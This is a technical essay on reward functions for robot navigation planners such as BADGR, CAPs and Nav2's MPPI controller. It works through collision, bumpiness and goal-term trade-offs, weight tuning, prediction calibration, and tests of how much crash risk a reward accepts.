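In the forest, a model car had to follow a path without hitting trees. The heading term adds a penalty of at most 2, for driving in the opposite direction, while a rise of one percentage point in the collision probability adds 5. The cosine also keeps the penalty for small heading errors low. An error of 10 degrees adds 0.015, less than 1 per cent of the maximum, whereas BADGR's angle term would already be at 5.6 per cent of its maximum. This gives the car room to weave around trees. After training on a circular path, CAPs succeeded in 75 per cent of runs on winding paths it had never driven, compared with 0 and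 8 per cent for the two versions of Q-learning that Kahn and colleagues tested.

The city reward, which took two hours to tune, has five terms. One of them, lane position, is 1 when the right lane is in the centre of the image, lower when it is off to one side, and 0 when it is out of sight. In 15 drives, the car avoided crashing in 73 per cent and reached the goal in 67 per cent. It averaged 6.7 metres per second, close to the target of 7, and was in the right lane 74 per cent of the time. The comparison methods stayed in the lane 98 and 100 per cent of the time but never reached a goal, so ranking by the lane term alone would have put them first.

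CAPs still crashed in about a quarter of the city drives. A higher collision weight helps only if the model predicts the crash and the planner has a safer plan to choose.

Both simulated rewards give the robot points for every step without a crash instead of deducting points for a crash. This makes no difference to a planner comparing plans of equal length, because 50 × (1 − c) equals 50 − 50 × c and every plan gets the same 50 per step. It can matter a great deal in trial-and-error training, because drives vary in length. A robot that gets 50 points for each step without a crash may learn to drive for as long as possible and never reach the goal.

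In the corridors, the reward multiplies instead of adding. The part in brackets lies between 0.9 and 1.05, and a certain collision reduces the reward to 0. The 1 inside the brackets keeps that part positive. Without it, a heading error of 90 degrees with no door in view would make the bracket −0.05, and crashing would raise the score to 0. Any reward gated by multiplication needs a gated part that can't become negative. BADGR's formula avoids the problem by replacing each cost with its maximum in a collision.

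The test consisted of five runs around a 75-metre loop with five intersections. The car completed 80 per cent of the runs without a crash, both with and without the door term. With the term, doors took up a 17 per cent larger share of the car's view, although the term could have added at most 0.05 to the reward per step. Sign errors are easy to make in such terms. As printed in the appendix, the reward for the comparison method adds 1 minus the door fraction, which favours looking away from doors. This error can hardly explain the method's poor result, since the method did just as badly without a door term.

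CAPs and BADGR treat all collisions alike, but many recent training rewards distinguish them. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot with a collision penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed, so a bump at 1 metre per second is penalised five times as heavily as contact at rest. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) deducts 1 for hitting a wall, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a cyclist and 2.5 for a child. To use either penalty with BADGR, the user would need a model that predicts the speed of an impact or what the robot would hit.

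The size of the penalty remains difficult to get right because, as Chen and colleagues note, a large one makes the robot too cautious and a small one leads to more collisions. They still deduct 100 when a crash ends a drive early, and they add a separate safety layer that corrects the robot's commands near obstacles. Without that layer, the success rate in the most crowded simulated rooms fell from 90 to 74 per cent.

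Multiplying terms has also become an alternative to summing many small rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) reward a simulated car for the share of the route it completes in each step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. They compared this reward with Roach, a popular one that adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. For each, they measured a driving score that combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

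With training batches of 256 samples, the summed reward scored 34 and the product scored 21. With batches of 1,024, the sum's score fell to 2 and the product's rose to 38. On many routes the car trained on the sum did not drive at all, because it earned points for position and orientation while standing still, which would have earned it nothing under the product.

### The roughness term

The penalty for a bumpy step can be larger than the reward for the progress it makes. Under the simplified campus reward from the beginning, a robot driving at 1 metre per second with four steps per second earns 0.25 for each step towards the goal and loses 0.5 if the step is bumpy. Crossing the lawn therefore gives a net reward of −0.25 per step, while standing still gives 0, so the robot stops at the edge of the lawn if the lawn is the only way to the goal.

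Multiplying the progress reward by a factor avoids this. If bumpy ground halves the reward, each step on the lawn still earns 0.125. *Beyond Policy Support* uses factors for this reason and keeps its comfort factor at or above 0.5. But this lower limit also restricts how far the robot will detour for a smooth ride. If a metre on the worst ground still counts as half a metre, the robot has little reason to take a detour more than about twice as long as the direct route. For a fragile load, the user may prefer a penalty that can stop the robot.

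The user also has to decide whether to count bumps per step or per metre. A lawn 4 metres wide takes 16 steps to cross at 1 metre per second and 8 steps at 2 metres per second. With a fixed penalty per bumpy step, as in BADGR's formula, crossing at the higher speed halves the total penalty, even though it probably shakes the robot harder. BADGR's model can predict a higher probability of bumpiness at higher speed, but once that probability is close to 1 it can't rise much further. Multiplying the bumpiness by the distance covered in each step removes this incentive to drive faster over bumpy ground.

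In the urban test described earlier, with five runs from each of five starting points, the bumpiness term cut BADGR's average bumpiness from 15.0 to 8.7. The standard deviations were 3.4 without the term and 4.4 with it, so the difference is large compared with the variation between runs. A robot that drove straight towards the goal reached it in only 5 of 25 runs, so the course required steering around obstacles.

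Because BADGR reached the goal every time in both versions, the test can't show whether a higher bumpiness weight would eventually prevent the robot from arriving. Kahn and colleagues also give no travel times for the urban runs, so the effect of the smoother ride on travel time is unknown.

The off-road task was only to reach the goal without colliding or getting stuck, again with 25 runs per method. The off-road collision label detects a jammed robot, so c also covered getting stuck. In one example, the LIDAR policy took a detour around a few strands of grass, and BADGR arrived 1.5 times faster. The LIDAR policy rarely crashed but sometimes stayed still in tall grass, so it would have scored well on the collision term and poorly on the goal term. The robot that drove straight ahead had the opposite problem, often hitting trees or getting stuck in thick grass.

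### The goal term

BADGR's goal term measures only direction. It works with a single GPS coordinate and no map, and it has a natural maximum. But a plan that moves 10 centimetres towards the goal gets the same score as one that moves 2 metres, so nothing in the formula rewards speed. Something else has to keep the robot moving, such as a minimum speed in the commands the planner can choose. CAPs fixed the speed in the corridors and added a speed term in the city. Close to the goal, a GPS error of a few metres can also reverse the calculated direction, so the robot needs a separate rule for deciding that it has arrived.

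Chen and colleagues multiply the cosine of the heading error by the forward speed. Driving straight towards the goal at 1 metre per second earns 15 points per step, driving 60 degrees off course at the same speed earns half as much, and standing still earns nothing from this term. They give the same weight to driving towards the most open direction. If the goal is straight ahead behind a wall and the opening is 90 degrees to the left, driving towards either one earns 15 points from the two terms combined. Driving diagonally between them earns 21, although that direction may lead to neither the goal nor the opening.

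Another remedy is a bonus for moving. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives a maze robot 0.02 points per step for walking forward, because it could otherwise avoid wall penalties by standing still. The robot could also earn the bonus by walking in circles, but a thousand steps would earn only 20 points, compared with 100 for reaching the goal.

**Remaining distance.** A penalty equal to the remaining distance encourages the robot to hurry, because each step far from the goal adds a large penalty. But the penalty grows without limit and is a hundred times larger at 100 metres than at 1 metre. He and colleagues therefore use the reward 1 − tanh(d/σ), where d is the distance and σ sets the scale. With σ = 10 metres, the reward is 0.54 at 5 metres and 0.04 at 20 metres, but at 50 metres it is practically zero and no longer guides the robot. They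 add a second version with σ = 2 metres for the final approach.

This form can reward the robot for staying near the goal without reaching it. URBAN-SIM's *Reward*, the documentation for the simulator that He and colleagues used, lists weights for a wheeled robot. The robot gains 2,000 points for arriving and loses 200 for a collision. Two distance terms have weights of 10 and 50, with scales of 5 metres and 1 metre. If they use the same tanh formula, a robot waiting 1 metre from the goal earns about 8 points from the wide term and 12 from the narrow one at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there forever earns a discounted total of 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 points, as much as arriving. Other terms reward movement, and a time limit reduces the value of waiting, so the robot may still learn to arrive. Users should check this sum before raising the weight of the narrow term.

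**Progress.** This term rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal at each step, rather than for being near it. Moving a metre away cancels the reward for moving a metre closer, so the total depends only on where the drive starts and ends. Two variants don't penalise steps away from the goal. One rewards every reduction in distance, and the other rewards the robot only when it gets closer than it has been before. The table compares them for four drives of five steps that start 10 metres from the goal.

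| Drive | Distance after each step (m) | Minus remaining distance | Progress | Forward steps only | New closest distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | −20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour around a wall | 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 | −40 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Back and forth | 8, 10, 8, 10, 8 | −44 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Standing still | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot keeps going back and forth for ten more steps, its total reward for forward steps rises to 16, more than the reward for reaching the goal. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this variant for a robot arm so that the arm can move away from its target to get around a pillar. Its reward also subtracts the remaining distance at every step, which makes going back and forth less rewarding.

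An ordinary progress reward neither rewards nor penalises going back and forth. According to *Think before Go* (2026), which studies robots that search for the place shown in a picture, this is why they easily start turning left and right or backtracking in confusing corridors. The paper's progress reward uses the length of the shortest passable route, which a simulator can calculate, so a necessary detour counts as progress from the first step. If the reward instead uses the straight-line distance to a GPS coordinate, the first step around a wall can count as moving away from the goal.

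Rewarding the robot only when it gets closer to the goal than ever before allows detours and gives nothing for going back and forth. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward for a four-legged robot, and *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) uses a similar one, with rings around the goal that each count only once. The robot still gets the full reward for entering a dead end that brings it closer to the goal, so Liang and colleagues also penalise returning to places it has already visited. Without that penalty, success in simulated drives to a series of goals fell from 79 to 71 per cent. A planner like BADGR's would need a memory to use the closest-distance reward, because the closest distance so far isn't part of the current image or plan.

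**Arrival.** A bonus for reaching the goal comes closest to what the user wants, and the robot can't collect it by circling or waiting nearby. But a planner that looks three seconds ahead gets no guidance from the bonus until the robot can reach the goal in that time, because every plan earns zero. In trial-and-error training, the robot has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn from the bonus. How much this matters depends on the task. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), adding a reward for approaching the target to a success-based reward improved the success rate by only 0.8 per cent and a measure that also counts path length by 2.5 per cent.

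Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky found a much larger effect on city routes with at least 150 metres between start and goal. They placed checkpoints every 15 metres along a route from a map and gave the robot 0.3 points the first time it reached each one, so ten checkpoints were worth as much as the 3-point bonus for reaching the goal. Without the checkpoint reward, success fell from 84 to 62 per cent, even though the robot could still see where the next checkpoints were. The share of drives with a collision hardly changed, from 12.3 to 13.0 per cent.

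Their reward also gives up to 1 point for closeness to the goal when a drive ends in a crash or runs out of time, so that the robot can learn from failures. A robot that covers nine tenths of the distance and then hits a wall loses 1 point for the crash, but gets 0.9 for closeness and keeps about 2.7 from nine checkpoints. Its total is about 2.6, while a robot that never leaves the start gets 0. By contrast, BADGR's gating gives a crash predicted within its short horizon the worst possible goal cost, even if the robot was on course.

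## Setting the weights

A weight is hard to interpret without its trade-off rate, which is how much more of one penalty the robot will accept to avoid one unit of another. Users can calculate these rates from BADGR's formula, but Kahn and colleagues give no values for its goal weight aP and bumpiness weight aB. The sample settings in their released code don't help either, because they turn on only the collision term or only the bumpiness term and set the goal weight to 0. The values below are therefore only illustrative.

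### Bumps against detours

Suppose the robot can drive straight towards the goal over grass, where the model predicts bumpy ground with probability 0.8 at each step. It can also take a paved path that leads 45 degrees off course, where the probability is 0.1. The collision predictions are the same for both. Leaving them out, the cost per step is

- grass: 0.8 × aB
- path: 0.25 × aP + 0.1 × aB

The robot takes the path when 0.7 × aB is greater than 0.25 × aP, or equivalently when aB/aP is above 0.25/0.7, about 0.36. Including the collision risk doesn't change this threshold, since it affects both sides in the same way. With aP = 1, the robot drives over the grass at aB = 0.3 and takes the path at aB = 0.4. Raising aB from 0.4 to 4 doesn't change the choice.

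More generally, the robot will accept a heading error of up to 180 × aB/aP degrees to avoid a step that is certain to be bumpy. If aB/aP is 0.5, that is 90 degrees. The path in the example lowers the probability of a bump by only 0.7, so the robot accepts up to 63 degrees.

Most users think about detours in metres or minutes, so a rate in degrees can surprise them. Suppose the goal is 40 metres away, and the path runs straight for 28 metres, turns a right-angled corner and runs another 28 metres to the goal. The goal is 45 degrees to one side at the start, and this angle grows to 90 degrees just before the corner. With a ratio of 0.5, the robot follows the path for about 14 metres, reaches its limit of 63 degrees and turns onto the grass with 32 metres still to go. It has made part of the detour but still gets most of the bumps. The ratio must be above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, to keep the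 robot on the path as far as the corner. A weight is therefore best tested at the point of a detour where the goal is furthest to the side, which may be well past the start.

### Collisions against bumps

Now let aP = 0.5 and aB = 0.25. The grass is as before, with a collision probability of 0.01 per step. The alternative is a narrow paved gap between two bicycle racks, which also leads straight towards the goal and has a bump probability of 0.1 and an unknown collision probability c. The costs per step are

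- grass: 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01) = 0.2155
- gap: c + 0.5 × c + 0.25 × [(1 − c) × 0.1 + c] = 0.025 + 1.725 × c

The two routes score equally at c = 0.11, so the robot takes the gap until the model predicts an 11 per cent chance of a collision at every step, eleven times the risk on the grass. At that level, if driving through the gap takes four steps and the risks are independent, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of hitting a rack.

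The rule that a collision dominates the other terms holds only when the collision is nearly certain. A certain collision carries a penalty of 1.75, while the worst possible step without one carries 0.75. But a 10 per cent risk of collision adds only about a tenth of 1.75 to the expected penalty, and a smoother ride can offset that.

A larger weight on the collision term fixes this. The table shows how much this lowers the limit for the gap. BADGR's formula has no collision weight, but dividing both aP and aB by the same number gives identical trade-offs, as the last column shows.

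| Collision weight | Robot takes the gap up to c = | Equivalent aP and aB with a collision weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| 17 | 0.020 | 0.029 and 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.005 and 0.0025 |

Bringing the limit down to 0.02 takes a weight of about 17. No weight can bring it below 0.01, because the grass carries that much risk itself. As a rule of thumb, the extra risk the robot accepts is aB times the difference in bump probability, divided by the sum of all three weights. (What total risk a reward function accepts compared with not driving at all is a separate calculation.)

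A very large collision weight can make the robot steer by noise in the network's predictions. At a weight of 100, an increase of half a percentage point in predicted collision risk lowers the reward by 0.5, as much as driving directly away from the goal instead of towards it. Predictions for two similar plans can probably differ by that much through noise alone.

### Overall scale and the planner's γ

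If a planner always executes the plan with the highest reward, only the ratios between the reward weights affect its choice. BADGR's planner averages its plans, weighting each by exp(γ × reward), so the overall scale of the reward weights also affects the result.

With aP = 0.5, aB = 0.25, plans of eight steps and no collision risk, the grass has a total penalty of 1.6, and the path that leads 45 degrees off course has a total penalty of 1.2. If these are the only two candidates and γ = 1, the path gets 60 per cent of the weight and the grass 40 per cent. The robot then steers about 27 degrees off course, over the grass beside the path. If the user multiplies all the reward weights by ten, the path gets 98 per cent and the robot steers 44 degrees off course.

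This matters for the last column of the table. A user who lowers aP and aB by a factor of 17 to make the robot more careful also shrinks the difference between path and grass from 0.4 to 0.024, so the path gets only 51 per cent of the weight. To get the intended behaviour, the user also has to raise γ by a factor of 17. Changing the planning horizon rescales the differences too. BADGR adds up the costs of all steps, so doubling the number of steps in a plan roughly doubles the score differences.

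Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, explains why with a derivation. Engineers usually write the planner's parameter γ as a temperature, λ = 1/γ. The exponential weights minimize the expected cost plus a penalty for departing from a prior, meaning the plans the planner would try by default. For BADGR these are noisy variants of the previous plan, so the planner is in effect penalized for abandoning that plan. The temperature sets how much this penalty counts relative to the expected cost. Only ratios matter here too, if the user counts the temperature as one of the weights.

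A similar result holds for policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions lead to the same exponentially weighted policy only if they differ by potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out along a route, by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same, or by both. Rescaling the rewards does neither, so it can change the policy.

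The right temperature can vary widely between tasks. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) tried values from 0.25 to 512 on four simulated tasks and chose 4 for one task, 64 for two and 128 for the last. Temperatures that were too low made the plan erratic because it rested on one or a few candidates, while temperatures that were too high let poor candidates dilute the good ones. A broad range of values worked on each task, so the user probably only needs to find the right order of magnitude.

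Software can also adjust the scale. *Comparative Analysis of Sampling-Based Trajectory Optimization for Deformable Robots* (2026) notes that normalizing the candidates' costs makes the temperature less sensitive to their absolute size. In *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the cost function for a robot arm, so nobody knows in advance how large the costs will be. The planner therefore averages the cost over the horizon and chooses a new temperature every time it plans, based on the effective sample size. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it measures how many candidates really contribute to the average. For two candidates with weights of 60 and 40 per cent it is 1.9, and for weights of 98 and 2 per cent it is 1.04. When all the candidates are about equally good, both methods can magnify differences that don't matter.

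### When the collision predictions are wrong

An error in the predictions works like a change in the weight, as with the puddle detector. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events occur. For example, a tenth of the steps that it gives a collision probability of 0.1 should end in a collision.

BADGR's training is likely to disturb this. Kahn and colleagues rebalanced the data so that the collision labels occurred in equal proportions. Rebalancing helps a network learn about rare events, but it also makes the network overestimate their probability. Suppose collisions made up 5 per cent of the original steps and 50 per cent after rebalancing. The odds of a collision rise from 5:95 to 1:1, a factor of 19, and a well-trained network will overstate the odds by that factor everywhere. It will predict a risk of 16 per cent when the true risk is 1 per cent. In the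 example with the bicycle racks, the limit of 0.11 would correspond to a true risk of 0.65 per cent.

For small risks, the rebalancing has about the same effect as a collision weight of 17 or more. This may be one reason BADGR crashed so rarely even though its formula seems to tolerate moderate risks. A user can undo the effect by dividing the predicted collision odds by 19. Kahn and colleagues also rebalanced the data for their separate bumpiness network, so its predictions are too high as well, by a factor that depends on how common bumps were.

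Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small robot driving 36 metres along a corridor among pedestrians. The planner multiplies the predicted collision probability by a weight, adds the result to each plan's cost, and rejects plans above a risk threshold. It calculates the probability from uncertain estimates of the robot's position and the pedestrians' future movements, and the experiment made each estimate either overconfident or underconfident.

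In the densest crowd, with both inputs overconfident, the mean predicted risk was 0.09 per cent, but the robot was in collision in 4.82 per cent of time steps, about 54 times the prediction. If the risk were underestimated by that factor at every step, a collision weight of 100 would have the same effect as a weight of just under 2 with accurate predictions. The predicted risk was also too low in the other eleven combinations of crowd density and confidence, by a factor of about two or more.

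The user could correct a constant shortfall by raising the weight, but the shortfall is rarely constant. Overstating the uncertainty to be safe does not always help either. When Serfling and colleagues made only the pedestrian predictions underconfident, the robot reached the goal in 95 per cent of runs in the densest crowd, though it took 57 seconds instead of 47. When they made the position estimate underconfident as well, the success rate fell to 67 per cent. The robot drove faster, and its mean predicted risk fell from 1.59 to 0.76 per cent. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. If the robot and the pedestrians could each be almost anywhere, the probability that they are in the same spot becomes small, so collision risk has little effect on the plan.

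The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. With both inputs overconfident it was 0.047, almost the same as the 0.048 that always predicting zero would have scored. Collisions are too rare for the Brier score to reveal the overconfidence. The log loss, which BADGR uses in training for yes-or-no events, was 1.04 for this setting and 0.13 for the best one. A simple table is easier to read. It groups predictions into ranges, such as 0 to 1 per cent and 1 to 5 per cent, and lists the number of collisions in each, using drives that nobody has rebalanced.

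For robots with no collision model, the navigation policy's own scores can be a poor substitute. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested such scores on policies that follow instructions such as "go past the sofa and stop at the door". It measured the probability that a step with a collision gets a higher risk score than a step without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the policies' scores, this probability ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. For several it was below 0.5, so a planner that used those scores as penalties would have favored the riskier steps. Depth measurements reached 0.76 to 0.83 on one of the benchmarks.

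Better-calibrated predictions can change the robot's behaviour even if the reward formula stays the same. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), planners that used better-calibrated predictions of pedestrians' movements intruded on people less often but took somewhat longer routes. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. Retraining a model is therefore a reason to check the weights again.

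### The default weights in Nav2

Nav2, the navigation software for the robot platform ROS 2, includes a planner that averages plans much as BADGR's does. Nav2's documentation, *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, lists a default weight for each term: 10 for staying close to the planned path, 5 for making progress along it, and 3.81 for keeping a distance from obstacles. The penalty for a collision is 1,000,000. The Jazzy release has the same values.

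For a default Nav2 plan, a collision adds as much cost as a mean distance of about 54 metres from the path, although the ratio of the two settings is 100,000 to 1. The planner multiplies the collision cost of 1,000,000 by 3.81/254, or 0.015, and divides by the number of points it checks along each plan (*cost_critic.cpp*). A default plan has 56 steps and the planner checks every second one, so it divides by 28 and the collision adds 536 to the cost. For the path term, the planner multiplies the weight of 10 by the plan's mean distance from the path in metres (*path_align_critic.cpp*). The table converts the obstacle costs into metres of mean distance from the path.

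| What happens in the plan | Added cost | Equivalent mean distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| One checked point is close to a collision | 0.16 | 1.6 cm |
| All 28 checked points are close to a collision | 4.5 | 45 cm |
| The plan contains a collision | 536 | 54 m |

A default plan lasts 2.8 seconds and covers at most 1.4 metres, so no plan can be 54 metres further from the path than another, and the collision cost in practice rules out plans that collide. It applies once to the whole plan, regardless of when the collision happens, which avoids the problem BADGR's formula has with crashes late in a plan. Its exact size hardly matters. Nav2's alternative obstacle term has a default collision cost of 100,000, and its sample configuration uses 10,000.

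The ban works because Nav2 uses an obstacle map to classify collisions as yes or no. If a user replaced this with predicted probabilities, there would be a trade-off again. A 1 per cent risk of collision would add a penalty of 5.4, the same as being 54 centimetres from the path.

The default temperature of 0.3 also has a physical meaning. A plan whose cost is 0.3 higher than the best one gets 37 per cent as much weight, and 0.3 corresponds to 3 centimetres of mean distance from the path. If the user doubled every weight, 1.5 centimetres would have the same effect. Nav2's code does compute what it calls normalized costs, but it only subtracts the lowest cost from all the others, so the differences between plans stay the same. (Nav2 also has a parameter called gamma, which balances smooth driving against low energy and is unrelated to BADGR's γ.)

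Steve Macenski, who develops the planner for Nav2, says he tuned the weights one at a time, starting with the obstacle term. He then raised the progress term until the robot would drive near obstacles, and set the path term last. If the obstacle weight is too high compared with the progress weight, the robot may not leave open space, because staying there is penalized less than moving on. He calls the best balance subjective and describes the defaults as a reasonable start for small robots.

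### Solving for the weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reports that even experts commonly use trial and error. It proposes choosing measurable outcomes first, then fitting the weights to a person's preferences. A user with two or three weights can do this by hand on a small scale, starting with pairs of routes where the right choice is obvious.

For fixed predictions, BADGR's cost is a weighted sum of known numbers, so each such judgment becomes an inequality in the weights. The routes below are the lawn (b = 0.8), paved paths (b = 0.1) and the gap between the bicycle racks (b = 0.1). The collision probability is 0.01 everywhere except in the gap.

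| The user is sure that | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|
| A path at 90 degrees to the goal is better than the lawn | aB > 0.71 × aP |
| The lawn is better than a path at 135 degrees to the goal | aB < 1.07 × aP |
| The lawn is better than the gap if the gap's collision probability is 0.03 | 0.675 × aB < 0.02 + 0.02 × aP |

The first two conditions put the ratio between 0.71 and 1.07, so the user might choose 0.9. The third then requires aP to be below 0.034. aP also needs a lower limit, because if it were tiny, the robot would go to great lengths to avoid even the smallest risk. If the user would certainly take the gap at a collision probability of 0.015, aP has to be above 0.008. Weights of aP = 0.02 and aB = 0.018 satisfy all four conditions, and with them the robot takes the gap up to a collision probability of 0.022.

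Choosing real places and using the model's predictions for them is better than making up the probabilities. If the model consistently overstates the risk, the resulting weights already account for it. Choices near the limits are the most informative, but only if the user is sure of them.

Sometimes no weights satisfy all the conditions. For example, a user may prefer the lawn to the path in one place and the path to the lawn in another, even though the model predicts the same events for each in both places. Further tuning won't help, because either a prediction is wrong or the user cares about something the formula doesn't include, such as a flower bed.

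The last step is to set γ. With these reward weights, the path at 90 degrees scores only 0.02 higher than the lawn over eight steps, so with γ = 1 the planner would give the two almost equal weight. Raising γ to about 200 gives the path 98 per cent of the weight.

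## Checking how much collision risk the reward accepts

The trade-off rates in the previous section compare one way of driving with another. Comparing a drive with staying still shows how much collision risk the reward function as a whole accepts. Knox and colleagues propose two tests for this, which need only arithmetic. A reward function that fails either test has a flaw, whereas the checks for missing and overlapping events only give a warning.

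### Comparing a drive with staying parked

Both tests use three imaginary trips. In trip A, the robot drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In trip B, it stays parked. In trip C, it arrives safely. G is the undiscounted total reward of a trip.

The simpler test is whether G(B) is larger than G(A). Almost everyone would rather leave a vehicle parked than send it out to a certain crash, so a reward function that gives the crash the higher total is wrong.

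The other test looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A).

Solving for p gives the indifference point, (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)). If the robot's real chance of arriving is above p, the reward function favours driving. The user can compare p with the success rate people would demand before deploying the robot. In an example from Knox and colleagues, crashing totals −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10. The indifference point is 5/20, or 0.25, so driving scores better than staying parked even for a robot that crashes on seven trips out of ten.

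To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance per collision, (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length. The 0.5 stands for the half trip that ends in the crash. With p = 0.25 and trips of 1 kilometre, the result is 0.83 kilometres per collision.

The simplified campus reward from the beginning gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 100 when a collision is certain. On a smooth 100-metre trip, crashing halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50 and arriving scores 100, so setting off matches the 0 for staying parked when the chance of arriving is one third. On a 400-metre trip, crashing halfway scores 200 − 100 = 100, which is more than staying parked, so the reward fails the simpler test. When progress earns points by the metre, a fixed collision penalty is a weaker deterrent on longer trips.

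A planner like BADGR's compares plans a few metres long and never adds up the reward for a whole trip, which makes the same reward look much stricter. A smooth 2-metre plan earns 2 points, so it ties with standing still when its collision probability is 0.02. A 400-metre trip contains 200 such stretches. If the robot took a 2 per cent risk on each, its chance of arriving would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. This is the worst case, since most stretches of a real route are safer. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of arriving even then, the collision weight would have to be about 40,000, and small errors in the predicted probabilities would then determine where the robot steers.

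### Rewards in research on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They examined ten of the papers closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they had to ask the other nine papers' authors for details. They could calculate the collision risk that the reward accepts for nine of the ten reward functions. In the remaining task, a collision appeared impossible.

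Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That function gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane, which is 100,000 times the maximum collision penalty.

Two systems passed. LeTS-Drive drives through crowds, and the other system crosses intersections where the car's view is blocked. The table shows their totals next to CARLA's.

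| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving | Indifference point | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None | – |
| Blocked intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash. That figure omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but their indifference point includes it.)

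LeTS-Drive gives no points for arriving. Driving scores better than staying parked only because it ends a time penalty of 1 point per second, which a parked car incurs for the full 120 seconds until the time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, the indifference point would rise from 0.96 to 0.99, so the time limit used in training changes how much collision risk the reward accepts.

Under all nine reward functions, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score better than a parked car. Under LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, it could crash about 2,000 times as often. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because simulators count light contact that nobody would report to the police and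 one of the reward functions was for a racing game, but these problems can hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers included shaping rewards, such as points for overtaking or penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, and two more papers were borderline. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 closely, including eight of these 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the actual objective. (A later section explains when shaping is safe.) Shaping can work against safety. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

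All eight groups that described how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied, much as Kahn and colleagues did for CAPs. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and streets used in those tests. They consider the method legitimate for tuning separate shaping rewards, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. Trial and error probably also explains why so many reward functions that favour a crash went unnoticed, since a car can drive acceptably in the tests while its reward ranks untested outcomes wrongly.

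*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other reward terms. It describes a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. Suppose the car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision that ends the drive. If the obstacle stays for more than ten seconds, the car loses fewer points by driving into it than by waiting.

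### Recent rewards for mobile robots

The same calculation works for newer navigation rewards. The figures below include only the terms that apply when a drive ends, so staying parked scores 0. The indifference point is then the collision penalty divided by the sum of the collision penalty and the arrival bonus.

He et al. use the 2,000-point arrival bonus and 200-point collision penalty mentioned earlier. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot called JESSI to drive among people. JESSI earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.5 for hitting a person or 0.05 for hitting an object. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) gives a simulated mobile robot 10 points for arriving. A collision ends the drive but deducts no points.

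| Reward function | Arrival bonus | Collision penalty | Driving beats staying parked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 2,000 | 200 | 9% success |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues, person | 1 | 0.5 | 33% success |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues, object | 1 | 0.05 | 5% success |
| Freitag and colleagues | 10 | 0 | 0% success |

Rewards and penalties that apply at every step can change these figures substantially. JESSI also receives 0.03 points for each unit of progress towards the goal. If the unit is a metre, getting 17 metres closer offsets the penalty for hitting a person, and getting 1.7 metres closer offsets the penalty for hitting an object.

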